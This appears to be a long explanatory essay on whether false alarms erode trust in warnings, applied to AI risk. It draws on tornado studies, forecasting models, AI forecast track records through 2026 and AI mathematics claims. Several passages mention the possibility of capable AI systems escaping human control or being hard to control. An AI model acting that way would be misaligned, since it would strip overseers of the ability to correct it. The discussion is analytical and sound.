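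Grace blames the fear of false alarms on "innumerate customs", but these neighbours can do the sums, so teaching them about probability would not bring them back. It would help more to make responding easier, or to tell them which warnings are serious. Suppose the boy gives ten warnings, eight when the chance of a wolf is 5% and two when it is 30%. If he only shouts "wolf", the chance of a wolf after a warning averages 10%, and neighbours with a ratio of 1 to 10 gain nothing by responding. If he shouts the probability each time, they can ignore the eight weak warnings and respond to the two strong ones, which takes 2 × *C* and prevents an expected loss of 6 × *C*.

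AI safety researchers often think a very small probability of disaster justifies a warning, because many of them count every future generation among the possible losses. A minister who would have to hold back an industry, or a security team that would have to work through the weekend, bears more of the burden of acting and may count fewer of the losses. Each side can be reasonable in how it weighs that burden against the losses and still find the other reckless or hysterical.

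Grace's readers disagreed about what a warner should do in this position. One thought an honest warner need not worry, because listeners can see how often she is right and adjust, whereas altering her warnings to manage their reactions confuses everybody. Another accepted that, because the public tends to punish false alarms, warners have a valid reason to save their credibility for when it is most needed, but thought people should criticise that tendency instead of resigning themselves to it.

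### Warning less often so that people listen

Roulston and Smith's model shows what a warner could gain by holding back. They assume that people respond less when warnings are less reliable, and look for the threshold that prevents the most harm. In the simplest version every probability from 0 to 100% comes up equally often, and the forecaster warns whenever the probability is above a threshold *t*. Days above the threshold then account for 1 − *t*² of all the expected damage. The model also assumes that the share of people who respond is equal to *t*, so that a forecaster who warns at 10% reaches only 10% of them. If responding costs very little, the share of the damage prevented is

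*t* × (1 − *t*²)

| Threshold for a warning | Share of damage prevented |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 58% | 38% |
| 90% | 17% |

The best threshold for issuing a warning is a probability of 1/√3, or about 58%, although the cost-loss rule alone would justify warning at almost any probability. Roulston and Smith noticed that 58% was close to the 60% threshold Britain's Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather.

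The assumption about how people respond is a guess, and Roulston and Smith say that the real relationship is poorly understood. They also tried more patient listeners, including a case where the cost-loss ratio was 0.01 and about 40% of people would still respond to a forecaster who warned whenever the probability of the event reached 1%. The best threshold was then about 30%, which cut the total expected cost by more than half. But when dangerous events were rare and listeners very impatient, raising the threshold saved less than 5%, because such listeners respond only to near-certain warnings, which a forecaster of rare events can almost never give.

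That last case most resembles a warning of an AI catastrophe. Few forecasters can honestly claim to be nearly certain that one will happen, so a researcher who keeps quiet until she is nearly certain may protect her reputation without preventing much harm.

In a simpler example, one warning system catches 95% of dangerous events but raises so many false alarms that only half the public responds. A stricter system catches 80%, and three-quarters of the public responds.

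| | Events caught | People who respond | Possible protection achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive system | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Strict system | 80% | 75% | 60% |

The strict system does better with these invented figures, but the sensitive one would do better if just over 63% of people responded to its warnings. If the extra false alarms lowered the response only from 75% to 70%, the sensitive system would reach 66.5%. The argument for warning less therefore depends on how much false alarms reduce the response, which only field studies can settle.

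Officials could also combine the two systems by issuing strict warnings as before and adding a weaker notice for, say, the next 15% of events. If a fifth of people act on the weaker notice, total protection rises from 60% to 63%, as long as the notices do not reduce trust in the strict warnings. One reader of the parable recommended something like this for biological threats, citing counter-terrorism officials, who monitor threats continuously and agree in advance how to respond at each alert level.

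Roulston and Smith thought that anyone who issues a plain warning is making hidden assumptions about what a response costs the listeners and how patient they are. In their view, forecasters who are not ready to defend those assumptions should still publish probabilities, but only probabilities, and leave the decision to the people who bear the cost. Experiments give this some support. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, report that earlier studies had found that people make better decisions with probabilities than with a best guess alone, though those decisions could still be better.

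### Keeping score

Probabilities help only if listeners can tell whether the forecaster is reliable. Grace proposes collecting detailed records of predictions by people and movements, and scoring them. The Brier score, a common method, averages the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes (1 for a wolf, 0 for none), so lower scores are better.

Suppose a wolf comes on five nights out of a hundred, and forecasts are scored so that lower is better. A boy who says "5%" every night scores 0.0475, while a boy who shouts "wolf" every night with certainty scores 0.95. A villager who always says there is no wolf scores 0.05, only slightly worse than the boy who says 5%. Exaggeration therefore shows up quickly in the scores, but the benefit of taking a small risk seriously takes much longer to appear.

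Scoring may also tempt people to be vague. One of Grace's readers suspected that warners are safest giving no timetable, and another replied that listeners should treat anyone who does this as a useless predictor. Even the results of careful surveys can be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys of AI forecasts, first reported one result as the probability that experts gave to very rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would later say that such progress had happened. The institute then corrected its report, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

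### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress, argued in an article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing the hype of AI company leaders. In October 2026 he compared his own and other people's forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress, and found that nearly everyone had expected too little (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events.

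| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

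Todd was more bullish than most of the panel on both tests, so the typical forecaster underestimated progress by even more. In the panel's early surveys, only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would master FrontierMath by the end of 2030.

By Todd's count, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Experts also did better than superforecasters in an earlier tournament, where both groups gave forecasts in 2022 on four AI milestones, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. For the gold medal, which AI systems won in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. But both groups overestimated progress on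 hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was.

The gap between the groups had nearly closed by spring 2026. Between 20 April and 11 May, the panel forecast how long a programming task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, using METR's measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd had predicted 6 hours, which still looked about right in October.

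The largest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which he had given a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts on the panel gave a 10% chance to an easier outcome, that AI would at least substantially help solve one by 2027.

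Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He had also expected test scores to rise by a similar number of points each year, but a rise from 2% to 4% often takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

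"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. The 421 people in Epoch AI's analysis predicted that the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 would be 40%, and it was 40.7%. They were somewhat too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems. Most had heard of the survey through X or a monthly newsletter from AI Digest, which ran it, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. So one group of very worried people judged the technology about right. But even they expected three leading companies to reach only $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

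This is good evidence that people who dismissed all talk of rapid progress as hype were wrong about these 18 months, but weaker evidence about the next 18, because the forecasts were not independent. Anyone who misjudged the underlying trend would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together. On wider effects, most forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. A company can also exaggerate what its latest model does even while the whole field is moving faster than outsiders expect.

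### The predictions of company leaders

Todd found that mostly only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that something they expected within six months would take six to 18 months. "Slightly" understates the error at the far end of that range, where the work takes three times as long as expected. But the error is at most a year, while AI reached its FrontierMath score more than three years earlier than Todd himself had forecast.

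Some of the leaders' dated predictions failed. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed, along with Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. Of the five forecasts the site had settled by August 2026, four had missed. The one success was the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pessimist who refuses to say when he expects catastrophe, had made a bet about the medal, and so was willing to date a step towards that catastrophe.

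The ledger and Todd disagree less than they seem to. The ledger collects the loudest predictions and marks each as a hit or a miss, so a prediction that comes true nine months late counts as a failure, while Todd would call it a small error. Nine months may not matter to someone deciding whether to invest or change career, but it does to someone who was told to expect mass layoffs by Christmas. Given this record, a sensible listener would adjust a leader's prediction about capability mainly by adding up to a year to the date. Musk's prediction is harder to adjust this way, because people could argue for years about when an AI system has become more intelligent than any human.

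### What the scores leave out

The warnings of catastrophe depend partly on rapid progress, a premise that the forecasts now support much better than they did in 2024. But the warnings also assume that very capable systems would be hard to control, or that criminals would use them faster than others could defend themselves. Being good at judging test scores and revenue does not guarantee good judgment about either assumption, so none of this settles whether the warnings are right.

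The 2022 tournament was partly an attempt to find out whether forecasters who were more accurate in the short term should be trusted more about long-term danger. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared each person's accuracy on them with their estimates of existential risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

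Scoring the catastrophe forecasts themselves would not help in time. Until the first wolf comes, the villager who always says there is no wolf has a perfect Brier score of 0, while the boy who gives a 5% chance has a score of 0.0025. An ordinary danger comes often enough for the boy's score to recover, but nobody could build up a record on human extinction, because the scores would no longer matter after it happened once.

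People who warn of a disaster can still give dated forecasts of the steps that should come before it. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that during 2025 OpenAI would raise from "medium" to "high" its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did so, which counts in favour of those who had warned that the capability was near. But the rating describes what a model could help someone do, so the forecast could come true without anyone attempting an attack.

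## Whether false alarms make people stop responding

Advice to give fewer AI warnings is usually based on the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people respond less to later warnings. Researchers have tried to measure this effect, mostly with severe weather warnings and automatic alarms, but they disagree about how large it is and whether it always occurs.

Even a small effect would matter if it built up over many false alarms. In 2014 an eruption of Mount Ontake in Japan killed 63 people. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) ran a forecasting model on past readings from the volcano. They estimated that acting on its alerts would have prevented about 90% of the losses but led to 40 false alarms. The estimate assumes that people would still have obeyed after those 40 false alarms. If each one made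 1% of the people still responding stop, 67% would respond to the next alert. If each made 5% stop, only 13% would. Officials at Ontake could have closed the summit trails without persuading every hiker, but most warnings work only if people choose to act on them.

### Tornado casualties

The US National Weather Service tracks its false-alarm ratio, the share of its warnings that turn out to be false alarms. For tornadoes the ratio is about three in four, so Americans in tornado-prone areas have received many false alarms that could have led them to stop responding.

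Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado deaths and injuries between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios, allowing for other differences such as the strength of the tornadoes and how much notice people had. A ratio one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between places, was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. The result held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods. They also estimated that the fall in the national ratio over the years studied had reduced deaths by 4–11%.

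These are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, not responses to warnings, so they couldn't tell whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it. Places with many false alarms may also be more dangerous for some other reason. For example, if local storms are hard to read on radar, forecasters may issue more false alarms and give vaguer warnings of real tornadoes.

### What people did after a warning

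For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households in places that had had a tornado or a tornado warning between 2008 and 2010. They completed 804 interviews about 17 events, each within about a month of the event. They then compared what people said they had done with their county's actual false-alarm ratio over three years.

People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to act. By the study's estimates, each ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%. If 70% of people would otherwise have acted, about 66% would after such an increase. The odds of taking shelter, compared with doing nothing, fell by about 39%.

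Yet the same people had little idea what the false alarm ratio was. When asked how frequent false alarms were on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half the warnings in most of these areas had been false. Their answers did not match the actual ratio once the researchers controlled for other factors, and did not predict whether they took action. This is hard to explain if people ignore warnings because they keep count of the false ones. They may instead get used to staying put after many uneventful warnings, without keeping count, or the counties with high ratios may differ in some unmeasured way. Asking people whether they still trust warnings could fail to detect such a habit.

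Trainor and colleagues call for "significant caution" about the link between false alarms and behaviour. Only 11% of the households they tried to interview took part, and women, white people and the over-65s were overrepresented. Most of the interviews followed real tornadoes, which may have made false alarms seem rare. The 804 people interviewed lived in only 17 places, so a few unusual counties could have produced the result.

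### Why the south-eastern surveys disagreed

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that the actual proportion of false alarms among tornado warnings in people's counties did not predict whether they had taken action after a warning. The survey, conducted online in the summer of 2016, covered about 4,000 adults in 12 south-eastern states, including about 1,000 who lived in mobile homes. On average, about 88% of tornado warnings in respondents' counties had been false alarms, but those who rated the frequency of false alarms in their area from 0 to 100 gave an average of 39.

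Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Given the margins of error in Lim and colleagues' results, a ten-point rise in the ratio is unlikely to have lowered the odds of acting by more than about 6%, a third of Trainor and colleagues' estimate. Differences in method may explain some of the gap. Trainor and colleagues asked about a particular warning a few weeks earlier, while Lim and colleagues relied on longer memories. About 30% of the south-eastern respondents lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false, and people used to a ratio of 85% may not notice one of 95%. Lim and colleagues also adjusted for how accurate people thought the alerts were. If false alarms discourage people by making alerts seem inaccurate, that adjustment would hide part of the effect.

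People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted on warnings, which Lim and colleagues call puzzling. One possible explanation is that people remember a false alarm better if they took shelter than if they ignored the warning.

About 58% of the respondents predicted that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 38% said they would second-guess it. People probably overestimate how well they would respond, so the reasons they gave for having done nothing in the past are more useful. Nearly three times as many said they had not believed the storm was a threat as said they had not believed the alert was accurate. So people can believe a warning is accurate and still decide that it does not apply to them.

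These studies can test the case for issuing fewer warnings. In the earlier comparison of two invented warning systems, the sensitive one did better than the strict one unless its extra false alarms cut the response from 75% to about 63%. By Trainor and colleagues' estimate for any protective action, the response would fall that far only if the sensitive system's false-alarm ratio were about 28 percentage points higher than the strict one's. By their estimate for sheltering, about 11 points would be enough. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters to issue a warning when in doubt.

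Failing to warn people can also damage a forecaster's reputation. Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and others in which both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered people's trust in the Weather Service and their intention to respond to warnings.

### Close calls and honest mistakes

Officially, a tornado warning is a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area before the warning expires. The warning still counts as a false alarm if a tornado lands just outside the area, though people who saw it pass may be grateful for the warning. "False alarms and close calls" (Barnes et al., 2007) proposed grading warnings along a continuum and separating real mistakes from reasonable forecasts that did not come true.

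Many members of the public already make that distinction. Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was. About 41% described a warning that was given for good reason but did not work out as predicted, and 35% described one given without good reason. Some of the second group thought a spotter had made a mistake, and others thought forecasters had lied. Another 7% thought of siren tests or faults, and 2% said false alarms don't exist. When a predicted event doesn't happen, people can therefore disagree about whether the warning should count against the forecaster.

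AI warnings leave even more room for this. Some people will remember OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 as a lie and others as a close call. Explaining afterwards why a warning did not come true might help, though the Weather Service has no regular way of doing so. OpenAI published follow-up reports on GPT-2, but far fewer people remember them than the original warning.

### Experiments with advice and alarms

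Laboratory experiments can change the number of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) gave 354 participants a forecast of the overnight temperature and a computer's advice on whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but failing to salt before a freeze cost much more. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that participants followed the advice less often when nine additional false alarms brought the total to 38 of the computer's 56 recommendations to salt. The effect was moderate, and Lim and colleagues note that lowering the share of false alarms did not significantly increase compliance.

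This is good evidence that false alarms themselves can reduce compliance, which the tornado studies could not establish. But the participants were playing a game in which they made dozens of nearly identical decisions, and their homes were not at risk.

Research on machine alarms is also mixed. Designers usually set alarms in factories, aircraft and hospitals to go off at the slightest sign of trouble, so most of the alarms are false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) cites many studies in which operators trusted such alarms less, reacted more slowly or stopped responding. But according to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026), drivers in some simulator studies braked sooner with a warning system than without one, even when more than 20% of its warnings were false. A driver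 who hears a beep can check the road almost at once, so a false alarm wastes very little time.

Song and Wolfe also explain why early warnings of rare dangers produce so many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision threatens on one stretch of road in every thousand. A detector catches 99% of these threats and goes off wrongly on only 1% of safe stretches. About 91% of its alarms will still be false, because safe stretches are so much more common. A high false-alarm ratio therefore doesn't prove that someone who warns of rare AI disasters is careless.

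Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment shows that people can trust a warning system too little or too much. Eighty students sorted products by the length of bars on a screen, with help from a system that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. The researchers designed the task so that students working alone would be less accurate than the 90% system but more accurate than the 70% one. The students relied too little on the 90% system, and telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their trust and accuracy. But they also followed the 70% system when they should have ignored it, and feedback did not stop this.

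### Magpies that learned whom to ignore

Silvestri, Morgan and Ridley (2019), in *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness to alarm*, tested whether listeners discount all alarms or only those from an unreliable source. They played recorded alarm calls to eight wild Western Australian magpies, each from a different group. Each bird heard eight calls from one member of its group while a rubber snake moved in the grass nearby, and eight calls from another member with no snake in view.

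| | Time spent on the lookout after the first call | After the eighth call |
|---|---|---|
| No snake | 59% | 9% |
| Model snake visible | 72% | 56% |

The birds that could see a snake had reason to stay alert whether or not they trusted the caller. So ten minutes later Silvestri and colleagues played one more call from each of the two group members, this time without a snake. The magpies responded more strongly to the one whose earlier calls had come with a snake, so they had learned to discount a particular caller's alarms rather than alarms in general.

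A result from eight birds over a few minutes is weak evidence about people, but it suggests that when one company loses credibility, others don't necessarily lose it too. Magpies can recognize each other's voices, but someone who reads that "AI experts" have issued another warning may not know whether they work for the company that was wrong last time. People who issue warnings and don't want to be doubted because of another company's mistake therefore have a reason to make clear who they are and who pays them.

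### Stating the probability

Several experiments suggest that people are more likely to keep heeding warnings that include a probability. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok had people play a game in which they could pay to avoid a loss or take the risk. Some received only a recommendation, and others received the probability of the loss. People given probabilities were more likely to protect themselves when the forecast called for it, while those given recommendations were more likely to carry on as usual when it didn't. Recommendations to act sounded more certain than they were, which made people more likely to stop following them after false alarms. Forecasts that gave both a recommendation and a probability had most of the benefits of each.

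Related road-salting experiments measured trust directly. People who saw the chance of freezing trusted the forecasts more than people who saw only an expected temperature, and their decisions suffered less when the forecasts became less accurate. Explaining the reasoning behind a recommendation seems less useful, and Bolton and Katok found little evidence that it could replace stating the probability.

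An AI company could copy the combined format by saying how likely it thinks a danger is and what people should do about it. But the players in these games saw the outcome of each round, and could learn that the probabilities were accurate. An estimated 10% chance that a model will help someone commit a terrible crime is much harder to check, and people could suspect the company of making it up.

### How AI warnings differ from storm warnings

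About a third of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed thought of false alarms as warnings given without good reason, even though weather forecasters do not profit from tornadoes. A company that profits from the system it warns about should expect more suspicion, so its false alarms may damage its credibility more than the tornado studies suggest. But people who never trusted AI companies have little trust to lose.

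Tornado warnings also come true or prove false quickly, usually within the hour, and people can see for themselves whether a tornado came. A warning that AI may one day escape human control could go decades without doing either. If people in tornado-prone areas misjudge a record they have lived through, the public is unlikely to judge an AI company's record much more accurately, so a company could keep people's trust even after several false alarms. People also have few chances to learn how reliable a company's warnings are. Wiczorek and Meyer's students made hundreds of decisions, while a company may warn the public a few times a year, about a different danger each time.

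The tornado studies measure whether people took shelter, but most AI warnings do not give ordinary people such a definite action to take. Security alerts are closer to storm warnings because they include instructions, and an alert such as PHP2Shell, the October 2026 warning about a common web programming language, can be checked within weeks. A warning about superintelligence might lead someone to support a law or vote differently, but it would be hard to tell how much the warning contributed.

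False alarms may also lead people to check a warning before acting on it. In Carnation, where a siren had repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real, although waiting was "probably not the right decision". In Lim and colleagues' survey, 55% said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. That delay could kill someone in the path of a tornado or a flood. Waiting to check would often be sensible after an AI announcement, when a security team may have days to test its own systems. The delay does more harm when outsiders cannot check the claim, as with the cryptography announcement of December 2026.

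### What the polls of 2026 show

In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Thirteen months earlier, a columnist had declared that GPT-5 had ended the perception of AI as a threat to humanity. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly.

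These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that years of hype and unfulfilled warnings have made most people dismiss the danger, since three-quarters told pollsters they were worried about human survival. However, the Quinnipiac figure combines mild and strong concern, and people may think AI is moving too fast because they fear for their jobs or dislike data centres.

The polls are much weaker evidence about the companies' credibility. Neither question was about whether people believed the companies' warnings, and people may fear AI partly because they distrust those building it. The polls also can't show how worried the public would have been if the companies had exaggerated less. Even if a cry-wolf effect had made a tenth of the audience stop listening to the warnings, a large majority could still be concerned.

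Polls also don't measure what people do, and Trainor and colleagues found a gap between what people thought about false alarms and how they acted. Expressing concern in a poll takes little effort, while acting on a warning may mean a weekend of repairs or the loss of a profitable product. A more direct test would be to show randomly chosen groups different records of a company's past warnings, then issue a new warning and see who installs an update or pays for a precaution. Adding a warning from an independent body would show whether people discount only the source that was wrong, as the magpies did, or everyone who warns about AI.

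## How mathematicians judged AI claims in 2025 and 2026

Mathematicians went through a rough version of that experiment. OpenAI made two large claims about problems set by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, a false one in October 2025 and a true one in May 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks those problems, judged both. Mathematics suits such a comparison because outsiders can usually check whether a claim is right.

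### Ten problems that others had already solved

Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X in October 2025 that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Nusca reported in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). On Bloom's website, "open" means only that he does not know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers he had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the claim embarrassing. Weil deleted his post, and colleagues who had spread the claim apologised.

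To "find" a solution can mean to work it out or to look it up. The Decoder criticised Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, for using the phrase although he knew what GPT-5 had actually done. Weil's version was worse, because a "previously unsolved" problem has no solution to look up.

People were right to conclude that GPT-5 had not solved the problems, but it was still useful to mathematicians, since finding forgotten papers saves a lot of work. Bloom thought its literature searching was "useful and impressive enough" without the exaggeration.

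### The unit distance problem

AI systems soon began solving Erdős problems, but mostly easy ones. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that about 50 problems were solved in early 2026, some by people, some by AI and some by both. Several solutions were no harder than challenging homework, and some mathematicians decided that all Erdős problems must be trivial. Bloom disagreed, and on 16 April he published his top ten to show how deep some of them were. The list became a useful test because Bloom had said which problems were hard before he knew which ones an AI would solve.

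On 20 May OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled a famous conjecture about one of the ten, the unit distance problem. Take nine dots on a sheet of paper and try to place as many pairs as possible exactly one inch apart. A straight line gives eight pairs and a three-by-three grid gives twelve, in the example that Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* uses. The problem asks for the largest possible number of pairs among *n* dots. In 1946 Erdős showed that a grid with much closer, carefully chosen spacing gives about

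*n*^(1 + *C* / log log *n*)

pairs, where *C* is a constant. As *n* grows, the exponent shrinks towards 1, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of dots. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

The model found arrangements of *n* dots with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than 0. OpenAI (2026) reported that Will Sawin of Princeton had since shown that δ can be 0.014. With that value, doubling the number of dots multiplies the number of pairs by about 2.02. This advantage over doubling is small, but it stays the same as the number of dots grows, while the advantage in Erdős's arrangement shrinks.

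Mathematicians can describe Erdős's grid with numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Sawin found that taking larger and larger pieces of one richer number system, an obvious way to improve on the grid, leads back to Erdős's result. The model instead kept the size of the piece fixed and moved to richer and richer number systems. Each gives a regular pattern of points in many dimensions, which the model projected onto the plane so that a great many pairs were one unit apart.

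### How OpenAI's second announcement differed

According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI checked the proof. They then asked Daniel Litt, a Toronto mathematician who knew the relevant number theory, to check it, and he was soon convinced it was correct. OpenAI also contacted others, including Bloom and Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Nine outside mathematicians wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which contains a shorter proof and each person's opinion of the result.

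| | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | GPT-5 had solved ten open problems | A new model had disproved one named conjecture |
| Checks before the announcement | Apparently none by outsiders | Two OpenAI researchers, then outside mathematicians |
| What OpenAI published | Posts on X | The proof, the companion paper and an abridged record of the model's reasoning |
| Bloom's verdict | "a dramatic misrepresentation" | "both surprising and impressive" |
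| What followed | OpenAI staff deleted posts and apologised | Sawin improved the result |

OpenAI did not have to repair its reputation before people believed its second claim, because nobody had to take its word for the proof. Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". Bloom had embarrassed OpenAI seven months earlier, so his agreement was stronger evidence than praise from an admirer. Showing him the proof was also a modest sign of OpenAI's confidence, since he could have embarrassed the company again if he had found a mistake.

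The nine mathematicians could vouch for the theorem, but not for everything OpenAI said about it. Scientific American reported that no outside expert had seen the model's original output, only an edited version of its reasoning, so readers must still trust OpenAI that the model worked alone. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, one of the nine, pointed out that one success does not show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong. She also objected that the model's paper failed to credit closely related earlier work. The theorem is about dots, so it cannot confirm the prediction in OpenAI's announcement that AI would soon play a serious part in creative research, "most importantly AI research itself".

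Several of the nine thought the problem was easier than it had looked. Most people had tried to prove Erdős right, and Wood believed the same experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one. Gowers at first mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture, and spent an evening wondering whether it might soon "be all over for mathematicians". He was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample, which he could imagine a computer reaching by trying lots of things.

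These doubts about how large a capability jump the result represented were reasonable, but Gowers did not expect them to last. He predicted that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard for mathematicians to dismiss as easier than expected.

### Too many proofs to read

Victor Wang, another of the nine, noticed that checking had gone smoothly because the argument was only a few pages long. He thought people might have been less willing to spend the time on a longer proof. Getting people to spend that time became a serious difficulty in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Three of them have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics.

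None of the three came with code in Lean, a language in which mathematicians write out a theorem and every step of its proof for a computer to check. A fairly small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, a few basic axioms and results it has already accepted. It checks every step, whereas a tired human referee might skip one because the conclusion sounds plausible.

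A successful check still proves only the statement in the code. Xena gives a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the line is false and nobody could prove it. A different mistake could produce a statement that is true, easy to prove and much weaker than the theorem in the paper.

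Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. The code often proved an intermediate result, and OpenAI had never claimed that it stated the main theorem. But readers who saw Lean code next to a paper could easily have assumed that a computer had checked the main theorem. So a company can publish correct, checked mathematics and still give a false impression of how much a computer has confirmed.

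By 2026, experts in checking proofs by computer had little doubt that AI could prove theorems. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) feared that rushing to turn all of mathematics into code would do lasting damage, but they agreed that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems".

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread along the number line. It involves the zeta function, which turns one complex number (a number with a real part and an imaginary part) into another. Bernhard Riemann guessed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the output is zero only when the real part of the input is exactly 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to any point stays very close to a known estimate.

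In August 2026 Anthropic announced a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie where Riemann said they do, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Howlett, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, wrote that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. James Maynard of Oxford saw no way to extend such approaches to the full problem, but praised Anthropic's post as "remarkably restrained". Howlett and Maynard may have been right about that paper, but anyone who took Howlett's article as a forecast was proved wrong within about three months.

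On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis. He had produced it with an unreleased version of Claude, by a different route that he said began with an OpenAI result on 6 October. The proof consisted of 17.4 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version had passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

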